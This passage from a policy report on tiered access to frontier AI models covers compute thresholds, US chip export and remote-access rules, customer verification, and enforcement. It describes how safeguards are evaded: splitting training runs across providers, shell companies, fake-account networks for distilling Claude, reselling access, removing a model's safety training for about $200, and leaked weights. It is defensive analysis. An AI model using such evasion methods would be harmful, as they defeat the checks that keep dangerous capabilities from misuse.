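That comes to about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $139 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Any provider would notice an order this large. Egan and Heim note that customers usually have to negotiate purchases in the tens of millions of dollars with a sales team, and must book thousands of chips in advance because they are scarce. The provider could therefore check the customer before the training started.

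For customers who buy more compute as they go, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. In this example, the warnings would come on day 50 and day 80. They might come sooner in practice, because developers also use compute for trial runs. Egan and Heim estimate that total compute, including trial runs, can be two to four times what the final training run uses.

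The customer could avoid the warnings by dividing the work among providers. If it used three equally, each would supply about a third of the threshold, and none would reach even the 50% warning. Some bank customers did something similar when US banks had to report cash transactions over $10,000. They split their money into smaller deposits, which Congress later made a crime.

Splitting a training run is harder than splitting a deposit, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and developers prefer to have them in one place. But a developer could use the providers in turn, training on 29,000 chips at the first for 33 days, saving the unfinished model, and continuing at the second. Each provider would notice a very large customer but would not know the total computing power used for the run.

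To add up the total, the providers would have to compare customers, which may conflict with US antitrust law because they are competitors. Egan and Heim recommend that the government publish guidance on what providers may share. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. It would help only if the customer used the same identity with both, so the providers would still need to find out who controls any shell companies.

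Misuse of an existing model is a bigger gap in tiered access to computing power, because it takes so little compute. The table uses the same chip speed and rental price as before.

| Job | Chips and time | Operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model at the US reporting threshold | 29,000 chips for 100 days | 10^26 | 100% |
| Train a model at the EU's systemic-risk threshold | 2,900 chips for 100 days | 10^25 | 10% |
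| Run Llama 3.1 405B on eight chips, without a break | 8 chips for a year | At most 10^23 | 0.1% |
| Remove a model's safety training for $200 | 1 chip for about four days | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.00014% |

A criminal who downloaded Llama 3.1 405B and ran it continuously on eight chips would need about a thousand years to reach the threshold. The last row shows what $200 buys. Lermen and colleagues spent less than that to remove the refusals from Llama 2-Chat 70B.

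A lower threshold would not solve this problem, because to catch the last job the government would have to investigate everyone who rents one chip for a few days, including many students. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss dangerous uses of smaller models, and it does not cover running finished models. A government can use a compute check to find out who is building the next frontier model, but the check does little to stop people from misusing one that is already public.

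### The 2024 cloud proposal and the AI Diffusion Rule

The first US plan for checking cloud customers arose from concern about hacking. In 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify and record who opened an account. In January 2024, the department proposed a rule that would have required providers to do this for foreign customers and to report any who trained large AI models that could help with malicious hacking.

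Egan and Heim had recommended combining the 2021 order with their own scheme, with a light check for every customer and a thorough one only for those near the frontier. The proposal had a similar structure but covered only foreign customers. American companies can also train dangerous models, and Egan and Heim wanted their scheme to support domestic safety rules too.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions. It put countries into three groups: close US allies, countries under US arms embargoes, and everywhere else. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), reviewers would have considered how sensitive the destination was, how much computing power was involved, and what security the recipient had agreed to.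 These are access tiers, but a buyer's tier depended largely on its country.

The rule covered closed-weight models as well as chips, but exempted open weights (JD Supra, 2025). The exemption made sense because an export licence cannot restrict a file that anybody can download. However, it also meant that a developer needed permission to send its weights to one company abroad but not to publish them for everybody. The EU's open-source exemption has a similar flaw, since it can require more paperwork from a more careful developer.

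Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS promised a replacement "in the future", and the replacement took 18 months.

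### Who may buy or rent chips in late 2026

For several years, Chinese companies have needed a licence for the most advanced US chips, wherever their offices are. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS reaffirmed this requirement in May 2026 because some companies were unsure whether it still covered foreign subsidiaries after the AI Diffusion Rule was dropped.

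The US has also relaxed part of the policy. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency now decides case by case on applications to sell the Nvidia H200 and similar or weaker chips to China, which it used to refuse. The exporter must certify that there are enough of the chips for US customers and that the recipient has shown adequate security procedures. An independent laboratory in the US must also test the chips.

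These rules were written for shipments and were much less clear about renting. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* relays a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, gained access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia. The Indonesian operator reportedly bought the chips only after finding the Chinese customer.

BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that provides a lot of compute to companies from Macau or from countries under US arms embargoes. Twenty-two countries are under such embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places.

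The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's peak speed with the number of bits in each operation. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts this into 758 H100 chips, or five racks of the newer GB200. INF Tech's order, reportedly for 32 racks, would have been almost seven times the threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import more than twice the threshold each year without a licence.

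At the chip speed used above, 758 H100s would need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. In one year, they could do about 10^25 FLOP, which is the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The US rule therefore covers amounts of computing power well below the frontier, but only for customers from particular countries.

The seller has to find out who the data centre's customers are. BIS expects it to obtain the data centre's own checks on them, including whether companies or people from the listed countries own or control any of them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that indirect access also counts, for instance when a customer from a permitted country trains a model for a Chinese company.

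The duties continue after the sale. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad may need a new authorisation if the data centre starts renting them to covered companies. Data centres that already provided this much compute to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement.

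BIS also added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Recipients headquartered in the US are exempt as long as the supplier sends monthly reports. The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this removed the control on model weights.

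The new rule does not apply to data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent 5,000 chips in Virginia without triggering the rule. Egan and Heim's scheme would have started with the providers that run these US data centres.

The other gap is that a company can, again, divide its work. BIS adds up compute across "linked" data centres, which share resources and workloads as a single system. A company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators would have 7,000 chips, but its rentals would not put any operator over the threshold. If the company joined the sites to train one model, BIS might well treat them as linked. But the company could run separate copies of a finished model at each site without joining them.

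It is also unclear whether BIS has the power to regulate rentals at all. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the agency used to advise that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. BIS had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it this power. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

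BIS went further and reinterpreted its older rule. It now says that sellers have needed a licence since 2023 if a covered company remotely used more than half of a data centre's compute. Companies that broke this rule should report themselves, though many probably don't know that they broke it. NDTV Profit reports that Nvidia will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. A court could still reject the agency's reading, but large suppliers seem unwilling to risk it.

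### Checking where the chips are

These rules all depend on chips staying where the buyer said they would be. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that smugglers typically import chips legally into a third country through a shell company, relabel them and send them on to China. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told the outlet that a shipment may contain anywhere from a handful of chips to as many as 10,000.

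One way to catch this is to measure how long a signal takes to reach the chip and return. A server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 45 milliseconds to answer a server there. A slow answer is weaker evidence of location, because the network may be busy. Several servers in different places would narrow down the location.

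The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would require some form of location check. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the bill would also accept site inspections or sworn statements from companies. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster says the company put nothing in writing.

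Nvidia's later actions suggest that location checks are at least feasible for some customers. On 30 November, the company said it would require some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, and that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia sets these conditions of sale itself, so it can change them. The Senate was considering whether to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill.

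A location check would not show who is using a chip remotely or what for. INF Tech's chips, for example, would have passed because they were in Indonesia, where the operator said they were. The bill also would not let anyone switch off a smuggled chip. Foster plans to propose a stricter system next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before it could connect. That would make hardware more like a hosted model, because someone could withdraw permission later.

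### Cost, privacy and other countries

Financial institutions in the US spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim's scheme should cost far less, because it would apply only to a small number of customers who can afford tens of millions of dollars of compute. The 2026 rule has a lower threshold and also affects much smaller businesses. Japan is not one of the countries where advanced chips need a licence regardless of how they will be used, but a data centre there may still have to trace the owners of all its customers before a supplier will sell it 800 of them.

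The basic scheme protects privacy fairly well, because a provider can count chip-hours and see how a customer wants its chips connected without looking at any code or data. Its main weakness is that the provider therefore has to take the customer's word for much else. Some cloud services use "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for the provider to see the customer's data. Egan and Heim hope that network traffic and similar signals will help distinguish training a model from running a finished one, but they leave this to further research.

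The 2026 rule requires more disclosure. Data centres have to tell their suppliers about their own customers, even though a supplier such as Nvidia may also compete with them in renting out compute. An independent auditor or BIS could receive the details instead and tell the supplier only whether the sale may go ahead.

A country that acts alone may also drive customers away. Egan and Heim estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide were large enough for a big training run, and that US companies owned most of them. If only US companies questioned their customers, those who valued privacy could move to competitors. Egan and Heim therefore wanted an international body to align the rules, like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

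The US has mostly relied on its position in the chip market. Its rules still apply to the chips once they are abroad, so they can bind a foreign data centre that has never dealt with the US government. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. This gives the US wide reach, but only as long as others want American chips. Chinese chips are slower and use more power, according to Telepolis, so a Chinese developer that switches to them pays more for the same training. American location checks may still give it another reason to switch. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether such features could serve as backdoors, which Nvidia denies.

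## How can a provider know who holds a tier?

A company that hosts models may not know who is using an account, because a customer can pass every check and later give the login to someone else. Data centre operators have the same problem with chips, since they can know exactly where the chips are without knowing who is using them.

To know who holds a tier, a provider has to check that the applicant is a real person, belongs to the organisation they name, has a legitimate purpose, and is the person using the account now. Good evidence for one of these claims may be no evidence for another. For example, a criminal can hold a genuine passport, and a thief can steal the password of an honest engineer at a well-known bank.

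### Evidence for the four claims

The easiest thing for a provider to check is that a person exists. Anthropic may request a live selfie along with a photo ID, which makes it harder to use a stolen document. A provider can also limit how many accounts one person opens by refusing to accept the same document twice. But a criminal can pay a stranger to apply, and a provider can't tell from a real name what the person plans to do.

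Providers mostly check that someone belongs to an organisation by looking at whether that person controls something the organisation owns. Anthropic wants organisations to apply from an address on their own email domain, and only an owner or administrator of the account can submit the application. A customer that gets Claude through a cloud company also runs a command to show that it administers the cloud account. These checks stop a stranger from applying on behalf of a company such as Microsoft.

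Checks on an organisation's registration number, email domain and administrator are weaker against a front organisation, because all three can be genuine. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that the Chinese developer MiniMax created a shell company, with no obvious links to itself, that resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

Purpose is the hardest claim to check because it concerns what the applicant will do later, so reviewers have to look at past work instead. Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This catches people who invent a career, but some criminals have a real record of security work. Anthropic describes a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransoms, who claimed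 to have earned bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000. The money came from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. A record of bug bounties can help an independent researcher get into a trusted access programme.

In biology, even the applicant may not know what their work is for. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, and Anthropic notes that most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive work. They could have answered a reviewer's questions honestly but incorrectly. Anthropic concludes from its recent biology cases that a classifier cannot reliably infer intent from highly technical requests, and that the only safe way to offer frontier biology capabilities is through trusted user programmes. A reviewer has more information than a classifier, such as the applicant's institution and funding, but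 still faces the difficulty of inferring intent.

Finally, the provider has to know that the approved person is still the one using the account. Login controls help with this. In the ShinyHunters cases, an attacker used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Customers in Anthropic's cyber programme must replace such keys at least every seven days, so the thief would have lost access within a week. A week is still long enough to do damage, since one of the group's breaches took only hours from first access to bulk data theft.

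A login that requires a physical key protects better against thieves, but it does not stop a holder from lending the key to a friend. Many requests also come from unattended software, where the provider can confirm which program is calling the model but not who started it.

### How many mistakes can a tier afford?

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a tier and 100 of them are ill-intentioned. If the provider's check stops 95% of those 100 and rejects 10% of the other 9,900, it admits 5 ill-intentioned applicants and turns away 990 honest ones.

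About 91% of the people the check rejects are honest, because honest applicants outnumber bad actors by 99 to 1 and even a modest error rate affects many of them. The check still keeps out most bad actors, who make up 1% of applicants but only about 0.06% of the people who get in.

Whether a check is good enough depends on how much harm one holder can do. Suppose a stricter check stops 99% of bad actors but also rejects 30% of everyone else.

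| | First check | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actors admitted | 5 | 1 |
| Honest applicants admitted | 8,910 | 6,930 |
| Honest applicants turned away | 990 | 2,970 |

The stricter check keeps out four more bad actors and turns away 1,980 more honest people, or 495 for each extra bad actor kept out. If a wrongful rejection costs $1,000 in wasted time and unfixed flaws, the stricter check is worth using only if the average bad actor would do more than $495,000 of harm. For a tier that helps people analyse malware, the harm may well be lower, in which case the provider should accept the five bad actors. For a tier that helps people attack the networks banks use to transfer money, one bad actor could do far more than $495,000 of harm.

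If misuse could kill thousands of people, the provider should care most about the chance that it happens at all. If each bad actor with access had an independent 10% chance of causing such a disaster, five of them would create about a 41% chance of at least one disaster. Even the 10% chance from a single bad actor is far too high. With a risk that high, no realistic check of applicants is enough by itself, and the provider also has to limit what approved holders can do.

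The example assumes that everybody applies once, but Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. If a bad actor had an independent 5% chance of approval each time, 14 applications over about three months would give them a slightly better than even chance of getting in. A reviewer who remembers earlier applications can prevent this, unless the applicant uses a new identity each time. Reapplying also helps honest applicants. If all 990 who were wrongly rejected applied again, with the same 10% chance of wrongful rejection, only 99 would still lack access.

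A provider can't calculate these figures well. It knows how many people it rejected, but it only finds out about the impostors it later catches.

### False accounts in bulk

Most of the public evidence about failed checks concerns ordinary accounts, which face much lighter checks than a restricted tier. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers often distill their own models, but Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and its terms did not permit this use.

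Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average was roughly 700 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could produce as many, so a single account might not have looked unusual. According to Anthropic, one network of resold accounts had more than 20,000 accounts running at once, mixed the copying with other customers' requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

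Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, information attached to the requests, and the infrastructure they used. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity. The post describes this evidence but does not include the underlying records, so outsiders have to rely largely on the account of Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused.

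TechInformed reported soon afterwards that none of the three had responded publicly. In September, three US agencies made similar accusations in a joint advisory. According to MeriTalk, the advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. China's commerce ministry replied the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. The article adds that the advisory gave no evidence. The ministry has a point about the technique, but the statements in the article do not address the alleged false accounts, which matter more for access tiers. The statements also come from the government, not from the companies.

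Anthropic later reported larger figures. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* describes a letter to two US senators in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April and June to Alibaba. In September, Anthropic put the total from May to July at over 151 million. The periods overlap, so the two totals can't be added together. At its peak, the campaign reportedly produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to about 860 per account. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another group.

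All these campaigns targeted models that anyone could sign up for. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only vetted users could reach. This is fairly weak evidence that vetting helps. Someone who wants to copy a model needs millions of answers, and a small tier where every user is identified is a bad place to collect them. Vetting may do less to deter a criminal who wants one working exploit, because that takes far fewer answers.

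Special programmes have also attracted false applicants. In February, Anthropic said people most often set up fraudulent accounts through educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations, and that it had strengthened verification for all three.

### The reported access to Mythos Preview

In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a small group had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission. One member was reportedly a contractor for Anthropic. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* dates the first access to the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. According to Bloomberg, the group had used the model continuously since then, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access.

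Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems, and said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The claim that the access occurred therefore relies on Bloomberg's reporting.

If the report is right, the failure lay in the controls that should have separated people with access to some of Anthropic's systems from people allowed to use this model. Stricter identity checks on Glasswing's partners would not have helped, because the contractor was presumably a real person with a real job.

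The case also shows a limit of giving a model to only a few chosen organisations. Glasswing began with about 50, but each has employees, contractors and suppliers, and Anthropic also has vendors. The security of the tier may therefore depend on thousands of people whom nobody vetted for it. A small tier lets the provider compare the accounts in use with a short list of approved ones. That comparison apparently failed to stop the group for about two weeks, perhaps because requests from a vendor's systems looked as if the vendor had made them.

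### Resellers, cloud platforms and missing records

Providers usually verify the account holder, but someone else may send the requests. On Anthropic's Team plans, approval for the lowest cyber tier applies to every user on the plan. This is reasonable for an ordinary employer, which knows its staff better than Anthropic could, but it works badly if the account holder is secretly a reseller.

Anthropic found that one reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer, a virologist, had Claude Opus 5 draft a grant application in about an hour for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The safeguards did not block the request, partly because the research focused on weakening the virus. Anthropic would not have learned anything about the virologist by checking the account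 holder more thoroughly, because the account holder was the reseller.

Some users do not know whose model they are using. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. These customers had never told Anthropic who they were or what they wanted, so Anthropic had no claims to verify.

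Trusted access programmes try to solve this problem by prohibiting resale. OpenAI also tells companies with customer-facing services to enable Daybreak only for internal projects and users. These rules give OpenAI a clear reason to close an account, but the company first has to detect the resale.

Cloud platforms cause a milder version of the problem because they divide the information between two companies. When a security firm uses Claude through Microsoft's cloud, it logs in to a service run by Microsoft, but Anthropic decides its tier. Anthropic therefore requires the firm to link its cloud subscription to an Anthropic account before it applies. Account networks can exploit this division. Anthropic said in February that these networks spread their traffic across its own service and several cloud platforms so that no single ban could stop them. Anthropic now shares technical warning signs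 with cloud providers and other AI companies, which should help them recognise a network when each sees only part of it.

Zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no record of prompts and outputs, makes it much harder to connect suspicious requests. A classifier can still block a dangerous request as it arrives. But many requests look harmless on their own, and the distillation campaigns became obvious only because similar prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic had the same difficulty with a user buying goods for the Russian government and defence industry, who asked for price quotes, tender documents and supplier lists that any purchasing clerk might need.

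Another case combined resale with missing records. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists from regions where it does not offer Claude. The platform would normally have handled such a request, and it used a service with zero data retention to hide what its users asked. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator returned within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention.

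Many organisations have good reasons to want no records kept, and most are not hiding anything. But without records, the provider has to rely much more on what it learned before it granted access. This is a good reason to decide on retention separately from access, as OpenAI does with Daybreak, where approval does not include zero data retention.

### Why nationality is harder to check than identity

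A provider may know who someone is without knowing their nationality. A US order on foreign nationals made this a practical problem for Anthropic in June 2026.

Documents that prove identity often do not show every citizenship a person holds. Anthropic accepts a passport, a driving licence, a state or provincial ID card, or a national identity card. A driving licence shows a name and a face but usually not citizenship. A passport shows one nationality, but its holder may have another.

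Location is a poor substitute for nationality. People who live or travel abroad connect from foreign internet addresses, as a French researcher in Boston does. Addresses are also easy to disguise. According to Anthropic, most of the 5,380 fraudulent accounts in Moonshot's network appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

Organisations are even harder to check. A company can be registered in one country, have owners in another and employ staff in several more. Anthropic excludes foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so it has to find out who owns a customer, as sellers of advanced chips now do with data centres. Even if Anthropic knows who owns a company, it still doesn't know the nationality of each employee using the model. It could ask employers to certify each user's nationality, but they may not have recorded it, and excluding staff because of their nationality could break discrimination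 law in some countries.

An applicant's nationality is also weak evidence of their purpose. In the error-rate example, a rule that excluded every foreign applicant would turn away many honest people and admit any criminal with the right passport. Governments may still want such a rule to keep capabilities from a rival state, but it does not replace the other checks.

### What the checks cost honest users

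Thorough verification requires a provider, or a company working for it, to handle copies of identity documents and photographs of faces. If the provider also keeps prompts, it can link a person's real name to everything they have asked. A security researcher's prompts could describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet. A thief would find these records valuable, and a government might demand them.

Anthropic's investigations show how much such information can reveal. In February, it said it had used information attached to requests to trace accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. In September, it described requests from some of Moonshot's customers, including an engineer whose requests exposed working passwords from several large Chinese companies. Anthropic had reasons to investigate, and it did not name these people. But a provider could use the same kind of information to identify a journalist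 or a competitor's employee.

Strict checks can also exclude legitimate users. In *Cut Off*, an essay on who will be able to use frontier AI, Leicht expects developers to respond to distillation with more burdensome customer checks. He worries that only firms that pass them will get direct access to new models. Everyone else would have to use limited products, some from the few start-ups that could afford the lawyers and lobbyists to get on the approved list. He thinks this would slow innovation and leave whole countries behind.

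This objection is strongest for the higher tiers, where a small company has to collect certificates and pay for security controls. It is weaker for an entry-level tier where an individual submits a photo ID and the provider aims to answer in two days. Even this tier disadvantages some people, such as a researcher who publishes under a pseudonym for safety or one whose government will not issue a passport.

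Providers can reduce these burdens by checking fewer people. When Anthropic's systems detect signs of abuse, such as resale or use from a country it does not serve, the company can require the user to verify their identity and ban the account if they fail. Most customers then never have to send a document. This approach suits ordinary access, where one mistake does limited harm, better than it suits a tier where the first misuse could be a disaster.

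Third-party credentials would let an applicant pass one thorough check and reuse the result. A professional body could confirm that someone is a qualified tester and issue a digital certificate, which OpenAI, Anthropic and others could accept without seeing the person's passport. Anthropic already relies on outside bodies to some extent, since accreditation from an organisation like CREST can help a testing firm qualify. But an impostor who fooled the issuer could enter every programme that trusted it, and an honest person whom the issuer rejected might have nowhere else to go. Several competing issuers would give honest applicants other options but might make fraud easier, because an impostor could apply to the least careful one.

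A zero-knowledge proof can hide even more, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An applicant could prove that they hold a valid tester's certificate without giving their name. The system could also produce the same anonymous code whenever that certificate is used with a particular provider, so that one person could not open many accounts there.

This would protect the pseudonymous researcher well, but it would not show what they intend to do. A holder could still lend the certificate to someone else. If an attack occurred, the provider could block the code but would not know whom to report. One compromise is to let the issuer reveal the name under a court order, although the researcher then has to trust the issuer and the court. That may be acceptable for a tier that helps people find flaws in their own software, but for tools that could damage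 a power grid, the provider probably needs to know the name from the start.

Customers could also hold the records themselves, as Anthropic plans to allow through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which was not generally available by early December 2026. This protects the privacy of prompts more than that of identity. It should suit organisations that the provider already has good reason to trust, but it would work badly with a secret reseller, which could ignore the alerts its own staff are meant to review. A provider could reduce this risk by having an independent auditor review a sample of the alerts. A hospital, for example, could then keep its records private from Anthropic without being the only one to check its own conduct.

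## What happens when someone breaks the conditions of a tier?

Suppose an approved security tester uses a permissive model to break into a company that never agreed to a test. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider can cut the tester off. If the tester has a copy of the weights, the provider can complain or go to court, but the copy keeps working.

### On a hosted service

The provider first has to notice the misuse. An exploit for an unauthorised target looks much like one for a security tester's paying client, and the provider usually doesn't know which systems the client has agreed to let the tester attack. The first sign may therefore be a complaint from the victim. If the provider has kept the tester's prompts and the model's answers, its staff can check whether the account wrote the exploit and what else it did. Without those records, they have to rely mostly on what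 the victim and the tester tell them.

Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts break its rules. For API customers, the warnings depend on how much of this behaviour there is across the account, so a company doesn't get one for every odd prompt. But at a large security firm, where many legitimate requests also look alarming, a single tester who misuses the model may be hard to spot.

The next step is to restrict access. Under the rules of its cyber programme, Anthropic may "review, narrow, or withdraw" access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Narrowing is useful because it lets a firm keep some access while Anthropic investigates. For example, a firm could drop from Red Team to Defense Access and still analyse malware.

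The terms OpenAI set for its cyber programme in August 2026 gave it even more freedom. It could take any action it thought necessary to protect its services or business, including suspending a customer without a refund or demanding more documents before access continued. Giving false information on the application form was a serious breach of contract, and so was failing to report that an answer had changed. A firm that changed its plans and forgot to tell OpenAI could therefore break the terms without harming anybody.

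Revoking access is fast, but it only stops future requests. The tester keeps any exploit the model has already written. If the provider suspends the whole firm, colleagues who did nothing wrong also lose access, possibly while they are dealing with an attack.

### Appeals

A banned Anthropic user can log in to the blocked account and fill in an appeal form. Members of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold can request a review. In both cases, Anthropic's own Safeguards team reconsiders the decision. The cyber programme's help page states when rejected applicants may reapply but describes no separate appeal for members whom Anthropic removes. OpenAI also accepts appeals, but its policy gives no deadline or criteria for reviewing them, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

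Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives figures for the first half of 2026, which can be compared with the company's figures for the previous six months. The percentages are calculated from Anthropic's rounded totals.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
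| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans as a share of all bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold, but overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them, but the totals don't show which.

They also don't show how many bans were wrong, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed in 2026. If 10.6% of all bans had been mistakes, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. That is probably much too high, because someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal for each one. But some honest users surely didn't appeal, so 42,000 is probably too low.

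These figures do not separate members of trusted access programmes from other users. A wrongful ban would usually harm those members more, since they may have built their security work around the model. A provider could reasonably suspend an account immediately when the possible harm is serious, as long as it then gives reasons and has someone who did not make the decision review it within a day or two.

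### After a gated download

If the tester got the weights through a gated download, the developer at least knows who received them. It can end the licence, demand that the tester delete the file, and sue for breach of contract. It may struggle to prove much of a loss, though, because most of the harm falls on the company the tester attacked. Even if the developer wins, it can't recall copies the tester has passed on.

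Limits on who may download a model's weights can fail quickly, as they did with Meta's first LLaMA models. Meta announced the models on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied, under a licence for non-commercial research. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Anyone could then download them through BitTorrent, where users copy pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down.

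Meta sent takedown requests, and the code-sharing site GitHub removed a tool that helped people download the files. By 10 March, a programmer had published software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. Meta never publicly named the leaker. It acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but said it still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness.

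To bring a contract claim, Meta would have needed to know whose copy of the weights had leaked. The fingerprints that Seger and colleagues later recommended might have shown this, but they would not have helped against the people who downloaded the weights from 4chan, who had never signed anything. Meta could try to use copyright against those people, but lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, which an automated training process produces.

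The leak caused little documented harm, and in July Meta released Llama 2 to almost everybody, including businesses. A developer would have much more to lose if the leaked model could find and exploit software flaws better than most experts.

### With open weights

When anyone can download a model, the developer often doesn't know that the tester has it. The licence may forbid the attack, but the developer has no account to close and may not know whom to sue.

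The best-known alleged breach involves the Chinese military. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some at an academy of the People's Liberation Army, had used a Llama model with 13 billion parameters to build ChatBIT, a tool meant to help with intelligence and operational decisions. Meta's terms prohibited military use. The company said that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised, but argued that one outdated model mattered little given how much China was investing in AI. Within days, Meta announced that US national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

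A lawsuit would have achieved little. Meta's licence sends disputes to courts in California, and a Chinese military academy could ignore their judgments. If Meta had won, it would have ended a permission that the researchers never had for this purpose, and ChatBIT would have worked as before. *Beyond the Binary* treats the episode as a sign that policymakers should worry less about licence terms and more about who can get the weights. That seems right for foreign armies and criminals, but a licence has more force against an American company with assets and customers to lose.

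The case is stronger evidence of poor enforcement than of harm. Reuters relied on research papers, and a paper about a military tool does not show that soldiers used it or gained any advantage from it.

### Why theft defeats every tier at once

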